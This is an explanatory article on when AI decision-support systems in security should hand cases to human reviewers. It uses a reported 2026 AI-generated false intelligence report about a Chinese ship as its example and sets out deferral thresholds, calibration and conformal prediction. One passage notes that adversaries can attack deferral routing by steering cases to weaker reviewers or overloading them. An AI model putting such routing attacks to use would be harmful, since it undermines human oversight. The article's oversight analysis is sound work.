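# Human review triggers in AI decision support: when a system should hand a security judgment to a person

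## What is a review trigger, and why does its timing matter?

A review trigger is a stated condition under which an AI decision-support system must pass a case to a person before anything further happens. Decision-support systems are software that informs or recommends a decision which a person or an organisation then takes. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such software to sort intelligence, rank targets and flag threats, and police forces and schools use it to screen for danger. Some of its output is wrong, and few organisations have the staff to check all of it, so someone has to decide in advance which cases a person will look at and when. In a handoff, the system passes the case and its accompanying information to a person, the reviewer, who can confirm, change or stop the proposed action.

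The timing of a review trigger matters more than it may seem. A false intelligence report that reached the US military in spring 2026 is a good example, because the mistake was passed along several times before anyone caught it.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

According to the report, which circulated during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) made the episode public on CNN that September, citing four anonymous sources. Other outlets repeated the story without independently confirming it. Three days later, neither the US nor the Chinese government had officially commented, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *US military AI hallucination “almost started a war” with China* (2026), a partisan source but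 specific on this point.

An analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the US military's commando forces, queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined openly available information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst went back to AI for help in writing up the result in the usual format for such reports, and the document then circulated through the military.

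Planning for an interception followed quickly. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the CNN passage on how far it got. Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and another source, said military planes were in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the planned operation. They found that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material, so they called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". That is one person's estimate, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest, but an armed seizure of a Chinese ship on false grounds would still have been serious.

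CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not give its destination either. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one, though a former senior US official cited in Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) said the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial products.

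The larger gap is in what we know about the use of AI itself. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, points out that the CNN report does not establish exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how the error eventually came to light. The retellings outline two uses of a chatbot but do not include the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer, or whether that answer came with sources or any sign of doubt. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three senior US senators have demanded investigations, and an inquiry with access to the chatbot's logs could settle most of these questions.

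### The same error, at a rising price

While the chatbot's answer was on one analyst's screen, the analyst could probably have corrected it by checking the manifest again or asking a colleague who knew the cargo. The second use of AI made the finding look like a conventional intelligence product, which Schuler suggests made it seem more solid than it was. To correct it, a reader would first have had to doubt a kind of document that officers habitually trust. Circulation made correction harder still, because a retraction has to reach everyone who has read the original and may have acted on it.

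Once the interception was under way, doubt alone could not stop it. Someone with authority over the operation had to call it off, while crews and commanders were working to a schedule that assumed they were right about the cargo. Once planes were in the air, there was even less time. The boarding by armed personnel was the point of no return, the step after which people can no longer stop or undo an action. If a discovery about the manifest had come after that, the United States could have released the ship and apologised, but China would by then have had to decide how to respond.

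A review therefore has a deadline, and it falls earlier than the point of no return, because the review itself takes time and so does the order to halt:

latest useful moment for the trigger = point of no return − (time to review + time for a halt order to arrive)

Suppose a boarding is due at 18:00. An intelligence officer needs two hours to retrieve the manifest and the intercepts and compare them, and a halt order takes twenty minutes to reach the boarding party. The trigger therefore has to fire by 15:40. If it fires at 17:00, the officer still gets the case but doesn't have time to compare the records, and can only guess or ask for a delay.

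Checking late still has advantages, and in this case it worked. Very few intelligence reports ever send aircraft into the air, so a rule that covers only those takes little of reviewers' time, and people tend to pay closer attention when danger is imminent. A check at the first step would have to cover many reports that never lead to anything. But nobody has explained why the officials looked again, which weakens the argument. If a standing rule required them to, the system worked, but only narrowly. If someone just had a hunch, the next false report may not be caught. A sensible arrangement might be a quick check of sources before a report circulates and a full check before forces move.

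### False alarms, misses and rare threats

The ship report was a false alarm because it treated a case that was harmless, at least in the respect that mattered, as a threat. The opposite mistake, treating a real threat as harmless, is a miss. A pause for review protects against false alarms, but the ship keeps sailing in the meantime, and if the cargo is real, the delay can turn a correct warning into a miss. Commanders therefore have a reason to hurry, and US officials also argue that the country must not fall behind China in military AI. But CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and they warned that pressure for faster intelligence could lead analysts to accept AI conclusions without enough verification, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Whether a pause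 is worthwhile depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

The odds that a flag is correct depend heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the threat is real. In another illustrative example, one of 10,000 ships carries weapons components, and a system always detects that ship but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags the guilty ship and about 100 innocent ones, so about 99 in every 100 flags are false, even though the system classifies about 99 per cent of all ships correctly. People who hear "99 per cent accurate" tend to expect about 99 in every 100 flags to be correct. When a threat is rare, a single uncorroborated flag is weak evidence, even from a good system.

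A system can also attach a confidence to each answer, meaning its stated probability that the answer is right. How useful that figure is depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers 90 per cent confidence, about nine in ten of them are correct. If only six in ten are correct, the system is overconfident, and a reader who takes the figure at face value will board too many ships. Calibration is measured over many answers, so we can't tell from the ship case alone whether the chatbot was well calibrated.

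The person who reads the answer may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, including signs the machine has not flagged. Keating thinks the ship report appears to be a textbook example. That may be right about the analyst, though it is hard to be sure without knowing what the analyst saw. The description fits the officers further along the chain less well, because they seem to have learned only at the end that AI had played a part. People cannot defer to a machine they do not know about, and these officers trusted a familiar format and the colleague behind it. Warning them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped much, but a plain note at the top of the report stating the chatbot's role and its sources might have.

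### Four places for a person

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several quite different arrangements. The practical difference between them is what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Applied to AI-assisted intelligence reports |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every case | No case proceeds | An officer must sign off each report before it circulates |
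| A person reviews selected cases | The selected cases wait and the rest proceed | A report that alleges nuclear cargo waits for a reviewer, and a routine one goes out |
| A person watches and can intervene | Every case proceeds | A duty officer sees reports go out and can recall one |
| A person audits afterwards | Every case has already proceeded | An inspector samples last month's reports for errors |

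A review trigger selects which cases a person reviews. Having an officer approve every case may be safer when there are only a handful a day, but with thousands, the officer has seconds for each. Someone who watches the system and steps in only to object can cover far more cases, but an action goes ahead if that person is distracted or unsure. An audit comes too late to change the decisions it examines, though it can reveal a pattern of errors that no single case would show, and so help improve the conditions for review. Under selective review, a bad case that meets none of those conditions goes ahead without anyone seeing it.

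Organisations often combine these arrangements without much planning. In the ship case, people took part at every stage, from the first query to the order to stand down, but CNN found no common rule about what they had to verify. Schuler reports that different parts of the US military and the intelligence community use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

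### Five kinds of trigger

The conditions that can send a case to a reviewer fall into five broad kinds.

- Low confidence: the system's confidence in its answer falls below a threshold, a value fixed beforehand at which the trigger fires.
- Unresolved conflict: sources, models or people disagree and the available evidence does not settle the matter, as when a manifest lists one cargo and an intercepted message suggests another.
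- Unfamiliar input: the case differs so much from those on which developers trained and tested the system that its past record is a poor guide.
- Stale or untraceable data: the information is too old to rely on, as it probably was before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, or nobody can follow it back to its origin.
- Severe or irreversible consequence: a mistake would do grave harm, or nobody could undo the action, however confident the system is.

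These triggers would not have worked equally well on the ship report. A low-confidence trigger helps only if the system assigns its answer low confidence, and a chatbot can give a wrong answer fluently. A conflict trigger needs a second source to compare with the first. Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made much the same point to the state newspaper Global Times. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that Tian wants to keep the traditional intelligence discipline of checking information against multiple sources.

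A trigger for untraceable data looks more promising. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and so much harder to see the data behind it. Of the five triggers, the one for severe consequence would have been the surest in this instance, because it does not depend on the chatbot. A plan to board another nuclear power's ship by force is enough to set it off, but if the trigger is tied to the plan, it fires late.

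### Checking the evidence and authorising the action

Whichever condition triggers the review, the reviewer may be asked either to check the evidence or to authorise the action. Checking the evidence means comparing a claim with the material it is based on, which here means reading the manifest and the intercepts to see whether they support the identification. A person can authorise the action without doing this. An officer asked whether to board a ship carrying nuclear components can weigh the law, the risk to the boarding party and Beijing's likely response, reach a defensible decision, and still be wrong, because the question assumed that the cargo had been correctly identified.

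Political commitments to human control mostly concern authorisation. In 2024 the United States and China jointly declared that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. This keeps a person at the last step but does not require them to have examined anything. Keating's counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system detected an apparent US missile launch. He correctly judged that the warning was false. People tend to think of Petrov when they ask for a human in the loop, and his contribution was to doubt the evidence.

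The two tasks often need different people. A commander can stop a boarding but may not have the time or training to interpret a cargo list, while an analyst who could spot the error in minutes may have no authority to stop the boarding. In the ship's case, a working trigger would have had to send the manifest and the intercepts to someone who could interpret them, and hold the boarding order until that person answered.

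## When is it worth stopping to ask a person?

A handoff takes a reviewer's time and delays the action, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh both. Engineers developed a rule for making that comparison more than fifty years ago, for machines that read printed characters, and researchers still build on it.

### The basic rule

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970; reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977), C. K. Chow set out the rule for when a machine that sorts patterns into classes should reject a pattern instead. Researchers now call this deferral, meaning that the system leaves a case to a person instead of deciding it. Chow showed that the machine should reject a pattern whenever its chance of error exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error, if a correct answer carries no loss. Hellman and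 Raviv restated the rule in terms of confidence in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970). The machine rejects a pattern when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold set by the relative losses from error and rejection.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to software agents built on large language models, which either act on their own prediction or pass it to a person. Suppose the system's answer is right with probability p, a correct action costs nothing, and the reviewer never makes a mistake. Then:

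expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of an error

cost of asking = cost of a review

hand over when p < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as stopping for a review, the system should ask a person when its confidence is below 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent. At 70 per cent confidence, the expected loss from acting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times the loss from a review, so the system should ask. At 80 per cent, it is 0.8 times the loss from a review, so the system should go ahead.

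DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove two theorems about this threshold. The first is that it has a lower expected cost than any other threshold if the system's confidence is perfectly calibrated. A higher threshold sends the reviewer some cases where acting would have had the lower expected cost, and a lower threshold makes the system act on some cases where asking would have. The second theorem covers a system whose confidence is always off by the same amount. If the system is 10 points too confident and the threshold is 75 per cent, it will act on cases where its real chance of being right is 65 per cent. In those cases, the expected cost of acting is 1.4 times the cost of a review. The expected cost rises with the size of the bias, in either direction. Most of the language models that the two researchers tested were miscalibrated.

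*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. They proposed using a separate threshold for each class of case.

Chow also worked out how much rejection it takes to get rid of errors. Take two classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart, and suppose both are equally common. Chow's formulas then give these figures, if the reviewer is always right:

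| Confidence threshold | Share of cases reviewed | Errors left, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no review) | 0% | 15.9% |
| 75% | 27% | 6.1% |
| 90% | 52% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.05% |

Up to the 75 per cent threshold, about one review in three prevents an error. Between 90 and 99 per cent, it takes about 22 reviews to prevent one. The exact numbers depend on how much the classes overlap, but Chow noted that removing the last errors usually takes an excessive amount of rejection.

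### When the reviewer can be wrong

Real reviewers make mistakes, and an action may have to wait for them. Let h be the probability that the reviewer gets the case wrong, and d the cost of the delay. Asking now costs the review, plus the delay, plus h times the cost of an error, and the rule becomes:

hand over when p < 1 − h − (cost of a review + d) ÷ cost of an error

Suppose an error causes a loss of 1,000 units, a review uses 10, the delay adds 40, and the reviewer is wrong one time in ten. The system should then ask a person when its confidence is below 1 − 0.1 − 50/1,000, or 85 per cent. At 80 per cent confidence, the expected loss is 200 from acting and 10 + 40 + (0.1 × 1,000) = 150 from asking. At 90 per cent, the expected loss from acting falls to 100, while the loss from asking is still 150.

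With a perfect reviewer, the system would hand off any case in which its confidence was below 95 per cent. With a reviewer who is wrong three times in ten, the threshold would drop to 65 per cent, because a handoff replaces the system's errors with the reviewer's. Someone who is wrong one time in ten cannot improve on a system that is also wrong one time in ten, even if the review is free and instant. At a threshold of 65 per cent, the system acts alone on many doubtful cases, so the organisation has a strong reason to train its reviewers or give them better information.

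h should be the reviewer's error rate on the cases the system hands over, which are the hard ones. An analyst who misjudges 5 per cent of all reports might misjudge 30 per cent of those on which the system had low confidence, because the same garbled intercept is hard for both to interpret. An organisation that uses the 5 per cent figure will greatly overestimate the benefit of handing cases over.

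### False alarms and misses

So far every error has had the same price. In security work a false alarm and a miss rarely do, so it helps to start from q, the probability that the threat is real. With a perfect reviewer there are three options:

- Treat the case as a threat, at an expected cost of (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm.
- Treat it as harmless, at an expected cost of q × cost of a miss.
- Ask, at the cost of a review.

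Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 200, a miss 50 and a review 2, and let q be the probability that the threat is real. Dismissing the case has an expected loss of 50q, which is greater than the loss from a review when q is above 4 per cent. Acting has an expected loss of 200(1 − q), which is greater than the loss from a review when q is below 99 per cent. Review is therefore the best choice when q is between 4 and 99 per cent. If the losses from a false alarm and a miss were swapped, the range would be 1 to 96 per cent.

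A review is most valuable at 80 per cent, where acting and dismissing both have an expected cost of 40. A review that cost more than 40 would never be worthwhile.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule in this two-sided form for cases where both kinds of error are equally bad, and notes that the system only has to place the probability on the correct side of each threshold. If the upper threshold is 80 per cent, a true probability of 88 per cent leads to the same decision as one of 96. Calibration tests for this purpose should therefore concentrate on cases near the thresholds.

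The value of q has to take the base rate into account. In the earlier example, where one ship in 10,000 carried weapons components, a flagged ship had only about a 1 per cent chance of carrying them. If a miss costs 50, ignoring the flag has an expected cost of about 0.5, which is less than the cost of a review. Once a miss costs more than about 200, as missing a shipment of nuclear components surely would on this scale, even this weak flag is worth reviewing. But someone who mistakes the system's 99 per cent accuracy for the probability that the ship is carrying components will place the same flag at the top edge of the band, where boarding without a check starts to look reasonable.

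### When an error would be very costly

A system needs more confidence to act alone as the consequences of a mistake grow. The table assumes a perfect reviewer, no cost of delay and a review cost of 1.

| Cost of an error | Confidence threshold | Error-free cases needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | about 30 |
| 100 | 99% | about 300 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | about 30,000 |

The last column uses a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If nobody has found an error in n independent cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that the system's true error rate is below about 3/n. This is because a system with error rate e has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n cases, and that chance falls to 5 per cent when e is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and medical researchers use it when a drug trial turns up no side effects. Showing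 with 95 per cent confidence that a system is wrong no more than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without an error, or about 47,000 if one error is found.

Few security organisations could assemble such a record. A unit handling ten comparable cases a day would need more than eight years, and by then the software and the adversary would have changed, so the early cases would no longer be comparable. Somebody would also have to establish the truth in every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no adverse events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. Similarly, a targeting system with no known errors may have made very few errors, or its users may not have gone back to check for them.

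Even a perfect confidence score has to be tested. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had language models answer each medical exam question 20 times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. When all 20 answers agreed, one model was right 79 per cent of the time and another 68 per cent. Both were small models, and the best current ones would probably do better. But an organisation would still need the 30,000 cases to know whether a score of 100 per cent meant the model was right 99.99 per cent of the time or 99 per cent.

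*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides the reasons for a system to abstain into ambiguity and novelty. In an ambiguous case, the evidence fits more than one answer, or the model is too simple to separate them. In a novel case, the input is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or an adversary has designed the input to mislead. A confidence score can capture ambiguity but miss novelty, since a model may give a wrong answer with high confidence when the input is very different from its training examples. One remedy the survey describes is a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before it reaches the model. Developers can add such a filter to an existing system, and it is easy to see why it stopped a case, but it cannot use the model's own uncertainty estimates.

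For severe actions, an organisation needs a trigger for human review that applies whatever confidence score the system reports, even if the system is good. If an error causes a loss of 10,000 units and a review uses 1, an unnecessary review wastes 1 unit. But if the system reports 99.99 per cent confidence and is right only 99 per cent of the time, skipping the review has an expected loss of 100 units. When nobody can tell these two situations apart, it makes sense to do the review.

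The earlier formula seems to contradict this, but it assumes that all of the reviewer's mistakes are equally harmful. Under that assumption, if the reviewer is wrong one time in ten, the threshold can never rise above 90 per cent, however serious the error, and a system that is right 99 per cent of the time would act alone. But when the system proposes a strike or a boarding and the reviewer can only confirm or stop it, wrongly confirming the action and wrongly stopping it cause very different amounts of harm.

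Suppose a proposal is right with probability 0.99, and the losses are 10,000 for a wrongful action, 50 for stopping a justified one, and 1 for the review itself. The reviewer passes one bad proposal in ten and blocks one good proposal in ten. Without a review, the expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. With one, it is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 for bad proposals that are passed, plus 0.99 × 0.1 × 50 for good ones that are blocked, plus 1 for the review, or about 16. A fallible reviewer can therefore be well worth having, but they have to look at the evidence independently. Someone who had read only the finished report about the Chinese ship would probably have let the error through almost every time.

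Mandatory review is hardest to justify when delay would be disastrous, such as when a missile is seconds from hitting a ship and a reviewer has no time to help. People can still decide beforehand, when they have time to think, where and when an automatic defence may fire.

### The review deadline

As in the ship case, a review has to start early enough to leave time for both the review and an order to stop the action. That deadline should allow for a slow review, not just a typical one. Suppose a truck will carry a suspect container out of a port at noon, after which customs officers will lose track of it. An order to hold the truck takes 10 minutes to get through. Half of all reviews finish within 40 minutes, and nine in ten finish within 90. Allowing 40 minutes means starting the review by 11:10, but half of the reviews that start at 11:10 will finish too late. Allowing 90 minutes means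 starting by 10:20. If a new case also waits half an hour for a free reviewer, the trigger has to fire by 9:50.

Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on the deadline. In the earlier example, with an error cost of 1,000 and a reviewer who is wrong one time in ten, a delay that cost 40 gave a threshold of 85 per cent. If the trigger fires early enough for the review to finish before anyone needs to act, the delay costs nothing and the threshold rises to 89 per cent. If it fires so late that the organisation must postpone an operation at a cost of 400, the threshold drops to 49 per cent, and the reviewer sees only cases where the system is more likely to be wrong than right. A review that finishes after the deadline cannot prevent an error unless the organisation postpones the operation. Much of the apparent trade-off between speed and safety therefore depends on how early the trigger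 fires.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold treats the reviewer's error rate as the same for every case, but people are good at some cases and poor at others. Suppose a system is right 70 per cent of the time on both blurred satellite images and long financial records, while an analyst is right on 90 per cent of the images and 60 per cent of the records. A threshold of 75 per cent sends both to the analyst, which lowers accuracy on the records from 70 to 60 per cent.

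Learning to defer trains a system to decide which cases to hand to a person. Developers collect past cases with the machine's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. From these records, the system learns both to make predictions and to recognise the kinds of case in which the person is likely to do better. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) presents the method as an extension of Chow's work. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024), a master's thesis on detecting bank fraud, contrasts the older approach, which considers only the model's confidence, with learning to defer, which also estimates how likely the human experts are to be right.

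The records are hard to get. Pearson notes that many of the methods need every expert's judgment on every training case, which organisations seldom have the staff to produce. In intelligence work, the truth may not emerge for years, if ever. The theory also assumes stable conditions. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists missing expert judgments, changes in how experts behave and limits on their availability as outside its analysis. It also warns of over-reliance on imperfect experts and unclear accountability when a model and a person share a decision.

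The assumption of stability is especially doubtful in security because adversaries adapt. Fraudsters change their methods in response to detection, as Pearson points out, and smugglers would do the same. Adversaries can also attack the routing rule directly. Montreuil describes attackers who steer cases towards weaker decision-makers or overload the human experts, and has developed defences with mathematical guarantees, though it is unclear how well these would work against a determined intelligence service. Pearson's second method is a simpler precaution that sends unfamiliar cases straight to people and uses the learned rule only for the rest. It performed better than existing methods when the data shifted, but that result comes from a simulation with artificial experts.

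### When there are too few reviewers

The rules so far assume that a reviewer is free to take every case. When reviewers are scarce, the best cases to send are those where the person's advantage over the system is largest, which may not be those where the system's confidence is lowest. Suppose an analyst has time for 20 cases. On one type, the system is right 50 per cent of the time and the analyst 55 per cent, so 20 reviews prevent one error on average. On another, the system is right 80 per cent of the time and the analyst 98 per cent, so 20 reviews prevent between three and four. A confidence threshold would use the analyst's time on the first type.

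Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that the best policy subtracts a fixed amount from each decision-maker's expected accuracy on a case, then gives the case to whoever has the highest result. This amount, which they call a shadow price, accounts for the decision-maker's limited time. With one person and one machine, the policy ranks cases by how much more accurate the person is expected to be than the machine, and sends the person as many from the top as they can handle. A decision-maker that is less accurate overall can still be the better choice for some cases. On a set of multiple-choice questions, one language model scored 32 per cent and another 47 per cent, but the weaker one did better on college chemistry.

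Saketos and colleagues add a queue. Each case that joins it makes later cases wait, so the cost of a handoff includes that extra waiting as well as the review:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review + cost of a longer queue) ÷ cost of an error

In their main experiments, an error cost four times as much as a review, so the basic rule would set the threshold at 75 per cent. Their formula also includes the cost of waiting, which lowers the threshold to about 69 per cent at most, even when the queue is empty. The threshold falls further as the queue grows, and when the queue is full the system has to act on everything. That may be tolerable for exam questions, but an organisation that requires review for some severe actions would have to keep reviewers in reserve for them or hold the actions until someone is free, because a reviewer with an endless queue may end up approving cases as a formality.

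In the same study, the system gets feedback only on the cases it hands over. If a few lucky results lead it to overestimate its accuracy on some type of case, it stops handing those over and gets no evidence to correct the estimate. The study's solution is for the system to use a deliberately low estimate of its accuracy until it has enough reviews to justify a higher one. On the medical questions, a version that took its confidence scores at face value had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the study's best learning method. The study's model assumes that experts are always right, which makes handoffs look more effective than they would be if experts made mistakes. A security organisation could get a similar benefit by sending reviewers a random sample of the cases on which the system is confident, which would also build up the kind of record that the rule of three requires.

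### Can anyone put a number on these costs?

One objection is that nobody knows the cost of a wrongful boarding or a missed attack. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that information about costs is usually unavailable in practice, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list their assumption of known, fixed costs as a limitation.

The rule needs only a ratio of how bad an error is to how burdensome a review is, and every confidence threshold implies one, even if nobody has calculated it. A team that lets a system act without review at 95 per cent confidence is treating one error as equal to 20 reviews, assuming its reviewers are reliable and delay does little harm. If a commander thinks wrongly boarding a ship is much worse than 20 checks by an analyst, the commander can tell that the threshold is too low without knowing the correct ratio.

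A rough range is often enough. If officials agree only that an error costs between 20 and 200 times as much as a review, the confidence threshold lies between 95 and 99.5 per cent. Any case below 95 per cent goes to a person, and officials disagree only about cases between the two figures. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers can partly avoid setting prices by ranking cases by how much better a person is likely to do than the system, although it still has to decide whether a miss counts for more than a false alarm.

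The objection is strongest where an error could kill people or start a war. Estimates of the harm might then differ by a factor of a thousand, and some people would refuse on principle to weigh lives against analysts' time. But any very high estimate raises the threshold for acting without review so close to 100 per cent that no realistic track record could meet it. People who reject the comparison can therefore agree on mandatory review with those who estimate the harm as very high.

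The result also depends on whose losses are counted. The agency that runs a system pays for the reviews, but much of the harm from an error falls on others, such as the crew of a wrongly boarded ship or a student whom police wrongly search. An agency that counts only its own expenses will set the threshold for acting without review too low, even if it calculates correctly.

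## Can an AI system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Any confidence threshold requires an estimate of how likely the system's answer is to be right. AI systems can produce this estimate in several ways, most of which are somewhat informative. In many tests, a model's high-confidence answers are right more often than its low-confidence ones. But the estimates are often much too high, and they are least reliable on hard or unfamiliar cases, where a reviewer would be most useful.

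### Reading or asking for the model's confidence

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a question has four options, a developer can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D, take the most probable option as the answer, and use its probability as the confidence. Many commercial providers do not give customers these probabilities, so users often have to ask the model to state its confidence.

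*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares three ways of asking a model how confident it is in an answer. The first is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the token "true". The second is to ask for a percentage. The third is to ask for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers convert to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1.

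To check calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured it for six freely downloadable models, before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. With confidence taken directly from the token probabilities, chatbot training raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points but raised the calibration error by 13. Putting the question in a chat format added almost 3 more points to the error.

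The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by 16 to 27 points on average. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence with little effort by presenting the model's answer as someone else's before asking the model to rate its confidence. The six models are smaller than today's leading ones, so the size of the effect may differ in those.

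When a model states its confidence as a percentage, it generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn from their training data how people express confidence, which is a poor guide to how often those people are right.

### Disagreement between answers

Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and see how much the answers vary. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a version called semantic entropy, which first groups the answers by meaning. "Centrifuge parts" and "components for a centrifuge" then count as one answer. The spread across the groups is:

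entropy = − sum of (share of answers in a group × log₂ of that share)

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 1, and if they split seven, two and one among three meanings, it is about 1.16. A trigger could fire whenever the entropy exceeds a set value.

Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, as they often did on the medical questions in the previous section. If a document is misleading, a model may misread it the same way every time. Asking models from different companies only partly solves this problem, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), six leading models answered financial questions from a folder of documents and tended to fail on the same ones. The average correlation between their results was 0.43, on a scale where 0 means unrelated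 and 1 means identical. It fell to 0.21 under a revised marking scheme that accepted more wordings of a correct answer, so the models' failures do overlap, but the extent is uncertain.

### Tests for unfamiliar input

A separate filter for unfamiliar input, like the one Hendrickx and colleagues describe, compares each case with the training data. In a simple version, the developer converts every training case into a list of numbers and measures how far a new case lies from its nearest neighbours. A case goes to a person if that distance exceeds a cut-off, which might be set so that only one ordinary case in 100 exceeds it.

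*Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* offers a more elaborate test. The test constructs an idealised distribution of cases on which the model would perform well and compares it with the distribution of the real data. If a case is much rarer in the idealised distribution than in the real one, the system declines to answer.

Both tests have weaknesses. Unusual cases are often easy, and a routine-looking document can be false. Organisations that buy access to a language model rarely have its training data, so they can only compare new cases with their own past ones.

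### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. In *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) use this procedure to decide when to ask a person.

Suppose a port has nine past cargoes whose contents inspectors have confirmed, and it wants sets of possible contents that include the true contents at least 80 per cent of the time. For each past cargo, an analyst subtracts the probability the model gave to the true contents from 1. A high score means the model gave the true contents a low probability. From lowest to highest, the nine scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90.

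The cut-off is 0.60, the score at position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. For a new ship, the system keeps every label with a score of 0.60 or less, which means a probability of at least 40 per cent.

| Ship | Machine parts | Weapons components | Medical equipment | Labels kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% | Machine parts | System answers |
| B | 48% | 44% | 8% | Machine parts, weapons components | Person decides |
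| C | 38% | 35% | 27% | None | Person decides |

The guarantee holds because, if the new cargo is the same sort of case as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. So the score has an 8 in 10 chance of being at or below the cut-off, in which case the set contains the true label. This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce larger sets and more handoffs. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could have arrived in any order without changing the statistics.

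Bary and colleagues send a case to a person whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one label, and choose the person with the best record of telling the remaining labels apart. On two collections of everyday photographs, the model and people together reached over 99 per cent accuracy and beat both the model alone and the best available person. They calibrated the method on 1,000 labelled images, far more than most security units would have.

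The guarantee covers all cases together, and the cases that the system answers alone can have a much higher error rate. Suppose a system with a 90 per cent guarantee handles 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and about 100 of its prediction sets don't contain the correct answer. If 400 sets contain both "yes" and "no", those sets can't be wrong, so all of the roughly 100 errors fall among the 600 cases the system answers alone, an error rate of about 17 per cent. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) corrected earlier analyses of this error rate. An organisation offered a 90 per cent guarantee should ask which cases the figure covers.

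### How current models perform

Calibration and ranking are separate abilities. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which cases to review. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this kind of example to explain why researchers should measure both.

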